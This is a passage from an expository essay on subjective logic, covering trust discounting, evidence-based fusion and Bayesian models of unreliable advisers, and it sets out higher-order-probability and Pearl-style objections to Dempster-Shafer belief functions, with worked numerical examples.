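Constraint fusion is subjective logic's counterpart to Dempster's rule. Jøsang's 2009 paper describes it as a normalised form of multiplication, the operation used for AND, but applied to two people's opinions about one question. For the inspectors' opinions it gives (0.64, 0.28, 0.08), which has less uncertainty than either of the other rules gives.

| Rule | Suitable situation | Result for the inspectors |
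|---|---|---|
| Cumulative fusion | separate observations of the same rate | (0.563, 0.313, 0.125) |
| Averaging fusion | different readings of the same observations | (0.500, 0.278, 0.222) |
| Constraint fusion | an answer that has to satisfy both opinions | (0.640, 0.280, 0.080) |

The name "constraint fusion" fits cases where each opinion limits which answers are acceptable. Zadeh's numbers give an odd result in a murder trial but a sensible one when two friends choose a restaurant. One friend badly wants Thai food and refuses sushi, the other badly wants sushi and refuses Thai food, and both would put up with pizza. Each assigns a mass of 0.99 to their favourite, 0.01 to pizza and 0 to the food they refuse. Constraint fusion puts all the mass on pizza, whereas averaging would split nearly all of it between Thai food and sushi, even though each is unacceptable to one friend. If no restaurant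 were acceptable to both, κ would be 1 and the rule would correctly give no answer.

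## Weakening testimony by trust in its source

Cumulative fusion takes every opinion at face value, which a judge can't do if she doubts that a witness is honest or knows what he is talking about. In such cases, subjective logic weakens the opinion by a rule called trust discounting. The rule gives sensible results for a single statement by a witness who may be unreliable, but it is harder to defend when the testimony summarises many observations.

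### The discounting formula

Alice has an opinion about whether Bob "is knowledgeable and will tell the truth", and t is her belief that he is and will. Bob tells her his opinion about x, which is (b, d, u, a). In 2001, Jøsang defined Alice's resulting opinion about x as

b′ = t·b

d′ = t·d

u′ = 1 − t·(b + d)

a′ = a

Shafer's 1976 book already included this rule for mass functions. The rule multiplies the mass of every set except the whole frame by 1 − c, where c is a discount rate, and moves the remainder to the whole frame. Jøsang's rule is the same with t = 1 − c. If Bob is reliable with probability t and his statements are otherwise uninformative, his masses keep a fraction t of their value and the rest supports no particular answer. Betty's unqualified statement that a tree has fallen on the car is the opinion (1, 0, 0). Discounting it with t = 0.9 gives (0.9, 0, 0.1), the same masses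 Shafer gave it.

The formula uses only Alice's belief in Bob. Her disbelief and her uncertainty about him both become uncertainty about x, so if she is sure he is unreliable, she has a vacuous opinion about x. Jøsang admits that discounting can be interpreted in different ways and that disbelief in an adviser is the hardest part to model. He chose to treat a distrusted adviser as someone who doesn't know the answer.

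This suits a careless or ignorant witness, who will sometimes be right by accident, but not one who reliably says the opposite of the truth, because Alice could learn as much from him as from an honest witness. Škorić and colleagues report that Jøsang and Touhid Bhuiyan later proposed a variant in which disbelief in an adviser who disbelieves x produces belief in x. Trust discounting is still in use. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) lists it among the techniques of two recent trust models, and *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to neural networks.

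### Three witnesses in court

In Jøsang's example, three witnesses testify about the accused, and each holds the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.5) about the same proposition. The judge trusts the first, distrusts the second and knows almost nothing about the third.

| Witness | Judge's trust (b, d, u) | Testimony after discounting | Equivalent favourable observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.81, 0, 0.19) | 8.53 |
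| Second | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Third | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | (0.09, 0, 0.91) | 0.20 |

Cumulative fusion adds up the last column. The total is 8.72, nearly all of it from the first witness, and it gives the judge the opinion (0.8135, 0, 0.1865, 0.5), with a projected probability of 0.907. If she had taken all three witnesses at face value, her belief would have been 0.964 instead of 0.8135.

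The formula discounts the stranger's testimony almost as heavily as that of the witness she distrusts. Yet with a base rate of 1/2, her projected probability of being reliable is 0.55 for the stranger and 0.05 for the distrusted witness. Škorić and colleagues remark that discounting by this projected probability would make as much sense as discounting by the belief. The stranger's testimony would then count as about two observations instead of a fifth of one.

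The example also mixes two interpretations of the masses, since discounting treats them as testimony that may be worthless and cumulative fusion treats them as counts. The accused either did it or didn't, so Dempster's rule suits independent witnesses better. It gives a belief of 0.827, which is close to Jøsang's figure only because the third witness adds little. If the judge trusted the third witness as much as the first, cumulative fusion would give 0.895 and Dempster's rule 0.964.

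### A ceiling on the evidence

Suppose Bob's opinion rests on r favourable and s unfavourable observations. Dividing b′ by u′ and multiplying by the prior weight W shows how many favourable observations remain after discounting:

r′ = W·t·r / [W + (1 − t)(r + s)]

Replacing r with s in the formula's numerator gives s′. The denominator contains the total r + s, so the share of Bob's evidence that remains depends on both how much evidence he had and how far Alice trusts him. In the table, t = 0.9, W = 2 and every report contains only favourable observations.

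| Bob's observations | After discounting | Share kept | Nine-tenths of the observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 86% | 0.9 |
| 18 | 8.5 | 47% | 16.2 |
| 198 | 16.3 | 8% | 178.2 |
| no limit | 18 | 0% | no limit |

Bob's advice can count for at most W·t/(1 − t) observations, which is 18 here, however many he has made. If Alice's trust involves no disbelief, this maximum equals the amount of evidence behind her trust. For example, the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) corresponds to 18 good experiences with Bob. Škorić and colleagues noticed the maximum but made an algebraic error and gave a quarter of its true value.

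A ceiling on Alice's belief is reasonable if Bob may be lying. There is then a one in ten chance that he invented the whole report, and he could invent 198 successes as easily as 18. Her belief should not rise above 0.9 just because he reports more successes.

Discounting is unreasonable if Bob is honest but loses one record in ten. Of 198 records, about 178 would reach Alice, and each would be as good as one she had made herself. Discounting would cut her belief to 0.891, although 178 successes justify 0.989. The trust opinion doesn't show which kind of unreliability she has in mind.

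Along a chain of advisers the beliefs are multiplied together, so the maximum number of observations that the last person's testimony can count for falls quickly. With five people in a row, each trusted at 0.9, that maximum is 2.9, however many observations the last person made. Jøsang requires the opinions in a chain to be independent, which means nobody may appear in it twice.

### Double counting in trust networks

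The ceiling applies to each report separately, so several reports from Bob can together exceed it. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob studies the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and Tuesday. His masses are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on Monday and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) on Tuesday. Alice's opinion about him is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

| Alice's method | Her masses about chocolate | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|
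| Fuse Bob's two opinions, then discount | (0.227, 0.324, 0.449) | 2.5 |
| Discount each opinion, then fuse | (0.314, 0.341, 0.345) | 3.8 |

Discounting does not distribute over fusion, so fusing observations and then discounting the result can give a different answer from discounting each observation and then fusing them. With t = 0.6, a single discounted opinion can count as at most 3 observations, and the second method exceeds this limit. The effect can be much larger. If Alice trusted Bob at 0.9 and he sent his 198 observations one at a time, they would count as about 170, compared with 16 if he sent them as one opinion.

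The second method is wrong if Alice's doubt is about Bob's honesty. He is then either honest on both days or dishonest on both, but fusing the discounted opinions treats his dishonesty on each day as a separate risk. Škorić and colleagues call this double counting, because Alice's evidence about Bob enters the result twice.

In a trust network, people often hear about one another through several routes that share a link. Subjective logic therefore requires a formula in which each link appears only once, but some networks have no such formula. In one example, user 1 trusts user 2, who trusts user 3. User 3 trusts users 4 and 5, both of whom trust user 6, and user 4 also trusts user 5. Because of that last link, no formula can include every link just once. Jøsang's remedies include deleting the least certain links, which discards information, and splitting a shared link into several, which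 doesn't work if the network contains a loop, such as two users who trust each other.

### Scaling the evidence instead

Škorić and colleagues propose evidence-based subjective logic, which keeps cumulative fusion but replaces discounting. Alice multiplies Bob's counts by a number g between 0 and 1 that depends only on her opinion about him:

r′ = g·r

s′ = g·s

This is the rule in the last column of the earlier table. Since g multiplies every observation equally, Alice gets the same result whether she fuses before or after scaling. In the chocolate example, g = 0.6 gives (0.359, 0.513, 0.128) either way. Trust only weights someone else's evidence and adds none, so a link can appear several times in a formula. Loops are also allowed, and a computer can handle them by repeating the calculation until the result stops changing.

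Škorić and colleagues leave the choice of g open. It could be Alice's belief in Bob, the square root of that belief, or her projected probability, which would give strangers the benefit of the doubt. They also consider making g proportional to the favourable evidence about Bob, which simplifies the algebra but ignores the unfavourable evidence.

Škorić and colleagues tested the rules on the network above, adding a seventh user who has seen 10 favourable and 90 unfavourable results. User 6 has had five good and five bad experiences of user 7. Ordinary discounting, with one link deleted, leaves user 1 with an uncertainty mass of 0.863, while scaling by belief leaves 0.046. When they raised the unfavourable results to 900, the unfavourable evidence reaching user 1 grew tenfold under scaling, from 37 to 375, but only from 0.28 to 0.32 under discounting. They count the tenfold growth as a success.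 That would be right if user 7 lost records, but user 6's bad experiences might equally mean that user 7 invents records.

The same test shows that a large amount of evidence can outweigh distrust of its source, even after scaling. User 1's belief in user 3 is only 0.54, but user 3 reports 500 good experiences of user 4. Scaling reduces these to 270, which still gives user 1 a belief of 0.99 in user 4. User 1 knows about user 4 only from user 3, so under ordinary discounting that belief could never exceed the belief in user 3. Škorić and colleagues acknowledge the danger that near-certain opinions can overwhelm direct experience, even when they come from someone the user hardly trusts.

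They also ran the method on records from Tribler, a file-sharing program, after grouping about 10,000 users into 200 clusters. Scaling by belief settled after 47 rounds, while a simple repeated version of ordinary discounting had not settled by the same standard after 1,000. This shows that the method is practical, but they had no correct answers to check its results against. They left deliberate attacks such as slander and self-promotion for later work.

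*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) tested a different pair of discounting and fusion rules against known true values. The resulting opinions were closer to the truth than those from Jøsang's rules, by 5 per cent in projected probability and by 56 per cent in a geometric measure of distance between opinions. Most of the gain therefore seems to be in the uncertainty. Because both rules changed at once, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from discounting.

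### A Bayesian model of a source who may lie

Muller and Schweitzer (2013), in *On Beta Models with Trust Chains*, use probability theory to derive the effect of advice. Each adviser has an unknown rate of honesty. When honest, he reports his true numbers of successes and failures. Otherwise he makes up numbers according to some lying strategy.

In the simplest case, a liar reports the right number of trials but picks the number of successes at random. If Alice has had 17 good experiences of Bob and one bad one, the probability that he is honest this time is 18/20 = 0.9. Suppose he reports that a machine succeeded 18 times out of 18. Alice's distribution for its success rate is then a mixture:

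0.9 × Beta(19, 1) + 0.1 × Beta(1, 1)

The first part applies if Bob is honest, and the second if he is lying, in which case she has learned nothing. The weight 0.9 is the projected probability of her trust opinion, whose belief is 0.85, so the projected probability is the right discount factor in this model.

Discounting Bob's report by 0.9 gives approximately Beta(9.5, 1), which has the correct mean, 0.905, but the wrong shape. Under this distribution, the chance that the machine fails more often than it succeeds is about 0.1 per cent. In the mixture, it is 5 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that Bob is lying.

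The difference becomes obvious when Alice tries the machine herself. The table shows her probability that the next trial will succeed under the three methods, each with a factor of 0.9.

| Method | Bob's report alone | After she sees one failure | After she sees three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | 0.905 | 0.604 | 0.214 |
| Discounting, then fusion | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.704 |
| Scaling the evidence, then fusion | 0.945 | 0.896 | 0.811 |

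In the mixture, a single failure cuts the probability that Bob was honest from 0.9 to 0.47, because a machine with the record he reported would rarely fail. After three failures, the probability is 0.02. The other two methods fix the weight of Bob's report in advance, so Alice's own experience can outweigh the report but can't make her trust Bob less.

Muller and Schweitzer prove that advice never leads to a Beta distribution in their model, except in trivial cases where the adviser always lies or always tells the truth, so no discounting rule that returns a binomial opinion can be exact. They suggest that subjective logic could use weighted sums of opinions instead. This would be accurate, but each new adviser can double the number of terms, so ten advisers could produce 1,024.

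The Bayesian answer also depends on how people lie. If Bob's made-up numbers happened to match the truth, Alice should accept his report in full. If he tended to reverse the truth, she should treat a favorable report as evidence against its subject. She also needs some idea of how many trials he could have seen, because a report of ten trials is certainly false if there was time for only nine. Muller and Schweitzer argue that every model of advice makes such assumptions, and that designers should state them openly. Jøsang's treatment of distrust is closest to assuming that lies are unrelated to the truth.

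*A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* goes further and argues that no model with both fusion and discounting can match a consistent set of beliefs if its uncertainty obeys certain natural rules. One rule is that fusing in more evidence never increases uncertainty. The paper sketches a proof that combines many trusted but conflicting reports so that they cancel out and leave total ignorance.

The example of Alice's machine is a reason to reject that rule. One failure raises the standard deviation of her mixture from 0.17 to 0.34, above the 0.29 of a flat distribution, because she now has to take seriously both the possibility that Bob is honest and the machine is good and the possibility that he is lying and the machine is poor. Under discounting and fusion, the same failure lowers her uncertainty mass from 0.19 to 0.17.

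## Whether Bayesian probability already records the weight of evidence

Ordinary probability theory represented Alice's doubts about Bob better than trust discounting did, which raises the question of whether a Bayesian needs opinions at all. Defenders of opinions argue that beliefs need a richer representation than probability because a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The amount of evidence affects how much people should revise their beliefs when they see new data and whether they should look for more.

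A Bayesian can agree that a single probability doesn't record the weight of evidence, but reject the conclusion that Bayesian probability can't record it. A person has credences in many propositions at once, and her evidence affects how those credences relate to one another.

### Two tosses instead of one

Ben has never tossed his coin and holds Beta(1, 1). Clara began with the same flat prior and has seen 99 heads and 99 tails from hers, so she holds Beta(100, 100). Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. The probability of two heads in a row is the average of p², which is

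P(two heads) = α(α + 1) / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)]

| Credence | Ben, Beta(1, 1) | Clara, Beta(100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Next toss lands heads | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Next two tosses both land heads | 0.333 | 0.251 |
| Next two tosses differ | 0.333 | 0.498 |
| Second toss lands heads if the first does | 0.667 | 0.502 |

Anyone could check these events by tossing the coin, and none of them involves an unknown probability. Ben's credences about the two tosses are closely linked, while Clara treats the tosses as almost independent.

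The same credences determine the uncertainty mass. Let P be a person's credence in heads on the next toss, and let P′ be her credence in heads on the toss after that if the next one lands heads. Rearranging the Beta formulas gives

α + β = (1 − P′) / (P′ − P)

u = W · (P′ − P) / (1 − P′)

With W = 2, u is 1 for Ben and 0.01 for Clara. The base rate a then gives b = P − a·u, and d = 1 − b − u. So once a and W are fixed, an opinion with nonzero uncertainty carries the same information as a Beta distribution that a Bayesian could hold.

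Ordinary expected values also reflect the amount of evidence. Suppose a stall charges 1 for a bet on heads and pays 1.90 if the coin lands heads. A single bet loses 0.05 on average for both Ben and Clara. If the stall allows a second bet on the same coin, Ben should make the first bet. Half the time he will see heads, and the second bet will then gain 1.90 × 0.667 − 1 = 0.267 on average. If he sees tails, he can stop. The whole plan gains 0.5 × 0.267 − 0.05, or about 0.083, on average. Clara should not bet, because even after a head her next bet would lose about 0.045 on average.

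### Kyburg's reduction

The philosopher Henry Kyburg gave a general version of this reply. In *Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg, 1987), he recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage felt surer of some of his probabilities than of others. Savage thought the feeling was useful only for choosing which probabilities to revise when they proved inconsistent. Other writers thought the difference called for second-order probabilities.

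Kyburg supposes that a person considers several probability functions P₁, P₂ and so on, and gives a second-order probability PP(i) to the possibility that Pᵢ is the correct one. Her credence in an outcome w must then be the average

P(w) = Σ PP(i) · Pᵢ(w), summing over i

If she bet at any other odds, an opponent could profit from the mismatch. When she calculates the expected value of an action, she sums terms that each contain the product PP(i) · Pᵢ(w), which is the joint probability that Pᵢ is correct and the outcome is w. For the coin that is equally likely to be fair or weighted to land heads nine times in ten, the joint probabilities are as follows.

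| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Weighted | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

The second-order probabilities are the row totals and the first-order probabilities are the column totals. Statisticians call such totals marginals.

Kyburg mistakenly writes the joint distribution as PP(i) · P(w), the product of the two marginals. This would give a probability of 0.35 that the coin is weighted and lands heads. Seeing a head would then leave the probability that the coin is weighted at 0.5, when it should rise to 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the sum in his derivation uses Pᵢ(w), but it does show that the marginals alone don't determine how a person will learn. Kyburg concedes that someone who keeps only the marginals may lose information, and that separating the two orders of probability may make some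 calculations easier.

Both probabilities in the table can be treated as degrees of belief about the same bet, although one might object that a coin's tendency to land heads is a physical fact, while the probability that the coin is weighted is a degree of belief. Kyburg considers a bet on the tenth roll of a die that may be loaded. The bettor's winnings depend on that roll, not on the long-run frequency, so a hypothesis about the loading matters to her only because it affects how strongly she should expect each result.

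### Pearl's contingencies

In the same year, Judea Pearl went further in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*. He argues that people needn't even write down a distribution over probabilities, because an ordinary causal model already implies one. A person is unsure of a probability when she can think of fairly likely contingencies that would change it substantially. His example is a coin from a gambler's basement, which has an 80 per cent chance of being fair, a 10 per cent chance of having a 0.6 probability of heads, and a 10 per cent chance of having a 0.4 probability of heads. The overall probability of heads is 0.5, and its variance across the contingencies is 0.002. A coin from someone's pocket is very unlikely to be biased in either of these ways, so the variance is close to zero.

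Pearl also borrows an example about a football match from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A team's chance of winning starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 for each of three conditions that holds: its star player escapes suspension (probability 0.4), the pitch is dry (0.7), and the players get a bonus (0.2). The overall probability of a win is 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.078. The forecaster then learns that the star will play and hears a weather report that favours a wet pitch by four to one. Her probability rises to 0.557 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063. She calculates both new figures using only the model that gave her the first probability. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) restates the point in modern terms, describing higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations that anyone can derive from the original model.

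The spread across contingencies isn't quite the weight of evidence, though. Suppose someone learns that the gambler did tamper with the coin, but not in which direction. The probability of heads is still 0.5, but the variance rises from 0.002 to 0.01. Keynes's weight, the quantity of relevant evidence, has increased even though she is now less confident in the 0.5. In one sense a Bayesian does record the weight, because conditionalization gives her a credence of 1 in everything she has learned. But this is only a list of her evidence, with no scale for measuring how much there is. The uncertainty mass provides such a scale when the evidence consists of comparable observations.

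The spread also doesn't depend only on the probabilities. Suppose a hidden bell rings if and only if a fair coin lands heads. Someone who listened for the bell would change her probability of heads to 1 if she heard it and 0 if she didn't, but learning that the bell exists shouldn't make her less confident in the 0.5. Pearl therefore excludes the effects of an event and counts only its direct causes and the other direct causes of whatever she has observed. He acknowledges that two causal models with the same joint distribution can give different levels of confidence.

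This qualifies his claim that confidence is built into classical probability, because confidence also depends on a judgement about causes. The difficulty arises for a single football match, where someone who chose different contingencies would get a different spread. Ben and Clara avoid it because their credences about long series of tosses fix a distribution over the long-run rate of heads.

In a footnote, Pearl describes a defective machine that makes 49 per cent of its coins with two heads, 49 per cent with two tails and the rest fair. The next coin it makes will land heads with probability 0.5, but few people would have much confidence in that figure, since one toss will move it to 0.99 or 0.01. If the coin lands heads once and tails once, it must be fair, and further tosses will not change the probability from 0.5.

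Bayes' rule handles this coin easily, but neither reading of an opinion can represent the state of belief. The chances are all known, so a mass function on heads and tails would put 0.5 on each and leave no mass uncommitted, as if the coin were certainly fair. On the Beta reading, P = 0.5 and P′ = 0.99 would require an uncertainty mass of 2 × 0.49/0.01 = 98, but the maximum is 1.

### What an unknown probability refers to

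In August 2001, Kathryn Laskey asked about higher-order probabilities on a mailing list for researchers on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. If probabilities apply only to propositions clear enough for a clairvoyant to call true or false, she asked, what does a higher-order probability refer to? Must there be a "true" probability that the clairvoyant could know?

Van Horn (2001), in *"Higher-order" probabilities*, answered on behalf of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who regarded probabilities as descriptions of a person's information. Jaynes would have called talk of true probabilities a "mind-projection fallacy", because it treats a person's information as a property of the world. Van Horn offered two other ways to understand the coin's unknown rate. The first uses de Finetti's proof that if a person considers every ordering of the same heads and tails equally probable, however long the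 series, her credences behave as if she had a distribution over a rate. The rate is then only a convenient parameter. Van Horn wasn't sure he found this satisfying, so he also suggested taking the rate to be the fraction of heads in a very long series of tosses.

With a flat prior, Ben's second-order distribution can be a distribution over the number of heads in a series of tosses, which someone could count. Even a short series is enough. Suppose Ben will toss his coin twice and considers zero, one and two heads equally likely. The probability of two heads is then 1/3, as in the table for Beta(1, 1). In a longer series, the probability that the first two tosses both land heads is also 1/3, if every possible number of heads is equally likely and, for a given number, so is every order.

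Jaynes himself used something like second-order probabilities. In *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003), a chapter of his textbook, he imagines a reasoning robot that has to search its entire memory whenever it meets a new problem. He wanted to let it store general conclusions instead of isolated facts, so he introduced a set of propositions written Aₚ. *The Ap Distribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Aₚ means the probability of A is p regardless of any further evidence. For a coin known to be fair, all the credence goes to p = 1/2. For a coin with either two heads or two tails, half goes to p = 0 and half to p = 1.

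Jaynes's motive was to save memory. Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 possible sequences, but someone with a Beta distribution need only remember the numbers of heads and tails. An opinion is a similar summary, and a Bayesian has no reason to object to it as a way to save memory.

According to *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Jaynes also held that probability theory is the only viable way to extend logic to degrees of certainty. He relied on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. But Cox assumed that a single real number represents how plausible a proposition is, so his theorem can't persuade someone who thinks two are necessary.

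### What the opinion format makes easier

Opinions may still be easier to state than a full probability model. Pearl's football forecaster must supply eleven probabilities, one for each of three conditions and one for a win under each of their eight combinations. An opinion takes only three free numbers. With a base rate of 1/2, the opinion (0.505, 0.445, 0.050, 0.5) matches her mean and standard deviation.

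The opinion leaves out some of the information in the forecaster's model. If she learns only that the star will play, her model raises the probability of a win to 0.59, but someone who kept only the opinion couldn't work this out. The opinion also corresponds to evidence from about 38 past matches, though the forecaster may not have watched any.

A better argument for opinions is that they report the weight of evidence explicitly. If Ben and Clara both report 1/2, a colleague who has to combine their estimates can't tell which deserves more weight. Having to report opinions would make them disclose the difference. Beta parameters would work just as well, and so would the numbers of heads and tails, which a reader can interpret without knowing W. This is therefore a good argument against reporting only a single probability, but it doesn't favour opinions over the usual statistical summaries.

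### Testimony about a single fact

The equivalence with Beta distributions is less help to the Bayesian when there is no frequency to estimate. Betty's report of a fallen tree gives Shafer a belief of 0.9, which is the chance that she is reliable. A Bayesian can use the same 0.9, but she needs two further numbers: the prior probability that a tree fell, π, and the probability q that Betty would report one if she were unreliable. Bayes' rule then gives

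P(tree fell | report) = π(0.9 + 0.1q) / [π(0.9 + 0.1q) + (1 − π) · 0.1q]

If π = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the answer is 0.16, because fallen trees are rare and an unreliable Betty would often report one anyway. If q is also 0.01, the answer is 0.901.

That second answer is the projected probability of the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.01). The two are exactly equal whenever q = π, because the formula then simplifies to 0.9 + 0.1π, which is b + a·u. So using the base rate to turn Betty's masses into a probability gives the Bayesian answer for a witness who, when unreliable, reports the event exactly as often as it happens. If a Bayesian has grounds for a different value of q, she should use it. If she has none, Shafer can say that he at least avoids inventing one by reporting a belief of 0.9, although that belief isn't the probability that a tree fell.

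### Refusing a precise prior

Other critics think a second-order distribution only moves the problem up a level. Ben's flat prior commits him to a probability of exactly 1/3 for two heads, while Jeffreys' prior would have given 3/8, and he has no evidence favouring either. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* asks why a person should be certain of the probability of a distribution when she is uncertain about the distribution itself. She could add a third level, but she must eventually either settle on exact numbers or leave something indeterminate. If she leaves something indeterminate, she gets a range of expected values for each action, just as if she had started with a range of probabilities.

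Kyburg's reduction doesn't answer this objection, and he didn't think rational probabilities had to be exact. In his theory, set out in *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, the probability of a statement is an interval within [0, 1]. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) allows a set of distributions at every level, so a person can be imprecise about her second-order probabilities too.

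Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty that nobody can measure with a probability. Bayesians often reply that people still have to act, and do best to settle on a probability. A person who can't foresee every possibility can reserve some credence for those she hasn't thought of, and can expect her credences to change a lot. This is sensible advice, but settling on a number doesn't prove that her beliefs were exact all along, just as taking one of two identical tins from a shelf doesn't prove that a shopper preferred it.

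Imprecise priors also have drawbacks. If Ben refuses to rule out any Beta prior, he can't learn. After seven heads and one tail, Beta(1, 991) gives the next head a probability of 0.008 and Beta(991, 1) gives it 0.998, and more extreme priors fill the rest of the range from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley avoids it by fixing the weight of the priors.

Another cost is dilation, where learning something makes a precise credence vague. A fair coin has landed out of Ben's sight, and X is an unrelated claim about which he knows nothing, so his credence in X covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A truthful friend then tells him that "the coin landed heads" and X are either both true or both false. For any particular probability x of X, the probability of heads becomes

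0.5x / [0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)] = x

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, Ben's credence in heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to that whole range. If the friend had said that only one of the two was true, Ben's credence in heads would have become 1 − x, which is just as vague.

Smith (2022) argues in *Respecting evidence* that belief functions avoid both problems. Dempster's rule does avoid dilation in this example. Ben starts with a mass of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails. After the friend's statement, he has 0.5 on "heads and X" and 0.5 on "tails and not-X", so his belief in heads stays at 0.5.

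The case for imprecision gives subjective logic only limited support. An opinion leaves some belief uncommitted, but it also requires an exact base rate, and its Beta distribution requires an exact prior weight. An analyst who objects to Ben's 1/3 has the same reason to object to Ben's opinion, (0, 0, 1, 0.5), because with W = 2 it also implies 1/3.

### Whether Dempster-Shafer theory is strictly more powerful

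People sometimes argue online that Dempster-Shafer theory is strictly more powerful than Bayesian probability because it gives Bayesian results when its uncertainty is set to zero. The premise is correct. When the frame is fixed, mass functions are also far more varied than probability distributions. With six suspects, a probability distribution has five free numbers and a mass function has 62. In Smith's example, the evidence is that the culprit is twice as likely to be a man as a woman. A mass function can put 2/3 on the men as a group and 1/3 on the women as a group, while a probability distribution has to divide those amounts among the individual suspects.

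But a Bayesian can change the frame. In the murder case, a probability distribution over whether the witness was sober or drunk, together with what each condition implies, contains all the information in the mass function.

Generality would also be an odd reason to choose belief functions, since sets of probabilities are even more general. Smith still prefers belief functions, partly because he finds them simpler and easier to interpret.

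On the Beta reading, binomial opinions can represent less than distributions over an unknown rate can. Every opinion corresponds to one of these distributions, but the distribution for a coin from Pearl's defective machine does not correspond to any opinion.

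## Objections to belief functions and which of them reach opinions

Belief functions are general, but they can still be a poor guide to what someone should believe. In 1990 Pearl examined how well they represent incomplete knowledge, update it with new evidence, and pool several pieces of evidence. He found serious faults in representation and updating, and argued that a simpler tool could do the pooling. An opinion's belief, disbelief and uncertainty (b, d and u) form a mass function, so his objections might apply to opinions too. But some may not, because opinions also have a base rate and cumulative fusion differs from Dempster's rule.

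### Knowledge that no mass function fits

Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and we know only that none of them has a probability above 1/2. Any one of them could have a probability of 0, so belief in each should be 0, and no single event can have any mass. Each event should have a plausibility of 1/2, so belief in the other two together must also be 1/2, which can only come from mass on that pair. The masses on the three pairs would then sum to 3/2, but masses must sum to 1, so no belief function fits.

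Pearl admits that people seldom know probability bounds so exactly. He thinks people more commonly know that two events each have a probability of 1/2 but not how the events are related. Denœux's two coin tosses, which no belief function can represent, have this form.

Pearl considers the handling of conditional knowledge the most serious gap in belief functions. An expert may be confident of the rule "if A, then B" without having a probability for A. Builders of expert systems usually encoded such a rule, held with certainty 0.9, as a mass of 0.9 on "not-A or B". If a second rule, "if not-A, then B", is held with certainty 0.7, Dempster's rule gives B a belief of only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because B is certain to follow only when both rules hold. Intuitively, the belief should be at least 0.7, because one of the two rules must apply.

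The belief keeps falling as the number of cases grows. In an example from Smets, three potential killers would each choose a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife with probability 0.8, and nobody knows how the killer will be selected. The belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, the chance that all three choose guns. Smets defended this figure by imagining that someone who loves knives picks the killer after seeing the weapons. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, asks what happens if the killer is certain to be picked before choosing a weapon. The answer then has to be 0.2, but the calculation that gives 0.008 cannot take this fact into account.

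### Beliefs that rise whatever the answer

In the three prisoners puzzle, Art gives himself, Bob and Carl equal chances of execution, and the guard names one of the other two as a prisoner who will go free. Pearl's frame includes both the condemned man and the guard's answer. The guard must name Carl if Bob is condemned, and Bob if Carl is condemned. If Art is condemned, the guard can name either, so the mass of 1/3 on Art being condemned covers both answers.

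When the guard names Carl, Dempster's rule moves all of Art's 1/3 to "Art is condemned and the guard names Carl". Bob's 1/3 stays and Carl's disappears, which leaves Art with 1/2. If the guard names Bob instead, the rule moves all of Art's 1/3 to "Art is condemned and the guard names Bob", and Art again ends up with 1/2.

No single way for the guard to behave can justify both results. Let q be the probability that he names Carl if Art is condemned. Bayes' rule gives

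P(Art condemned | guard names Carl) = q / (1 + q)

P(Art condemned | guard names Bob) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The first formula gives 1/2 only if q = 1, and the second only if q = 0. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this pattern sure loss, because anyone who bets on such beliefs can lose money for certain. Before the guard speaks, a bettor with a belief of 1/3 would sell a ticket that pays 1 if Art is executed for 0.40. Afterwards, his belief would be 1/2 whichever name he heard, so he would buy the ticket back for 0.45 and lose 0.05.

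The puzzle does not depend on the rescaling in Dempster's rule, because it also arises in an example from Pearl in which nothing conflicts. Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey, and Peter guesses which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Neither result of the toss proves that Paul will win, so his belief in winning is 0. It rises to 1/2 if he learns that the sandwich is ham, and also if he learns that it is turkey. As Paul points out, his chance is already 1/2 before he learns which it is. Pearl's "sandwich principle" is that if two opposite assumptions lead to two degrees of belief, the degree of belief without either assumption should lie between them.

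A related fault undermines the advantage that Smith found in belief functions. In the example of the coin and the unrelated claim X, Dempster's rule keeps Ben's belief in heads at 0.5, but it also narrows his belief interval for X from [0, 1] to exactly 0.5, whichever of the two things his friend says. Gong and Meng call this contraction, the opposite of dilation, and find it just as unsettling. Ben could have predicted the change before his friend spoke, so he seems to have gained knowledge about X without evidence.

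Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, a paper that dates from 1990, offer a different rule. They condition every probability distribution that fits the masses and take the lowest and highest results:

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not-A ∩ B)]

For Art, this gives the interval from 0 to 1/2, which is the range of q / (1 + q). They also explain Dempster's 1/2, which is the right probability under the extra assumption that the guard names Carl whenever he can.

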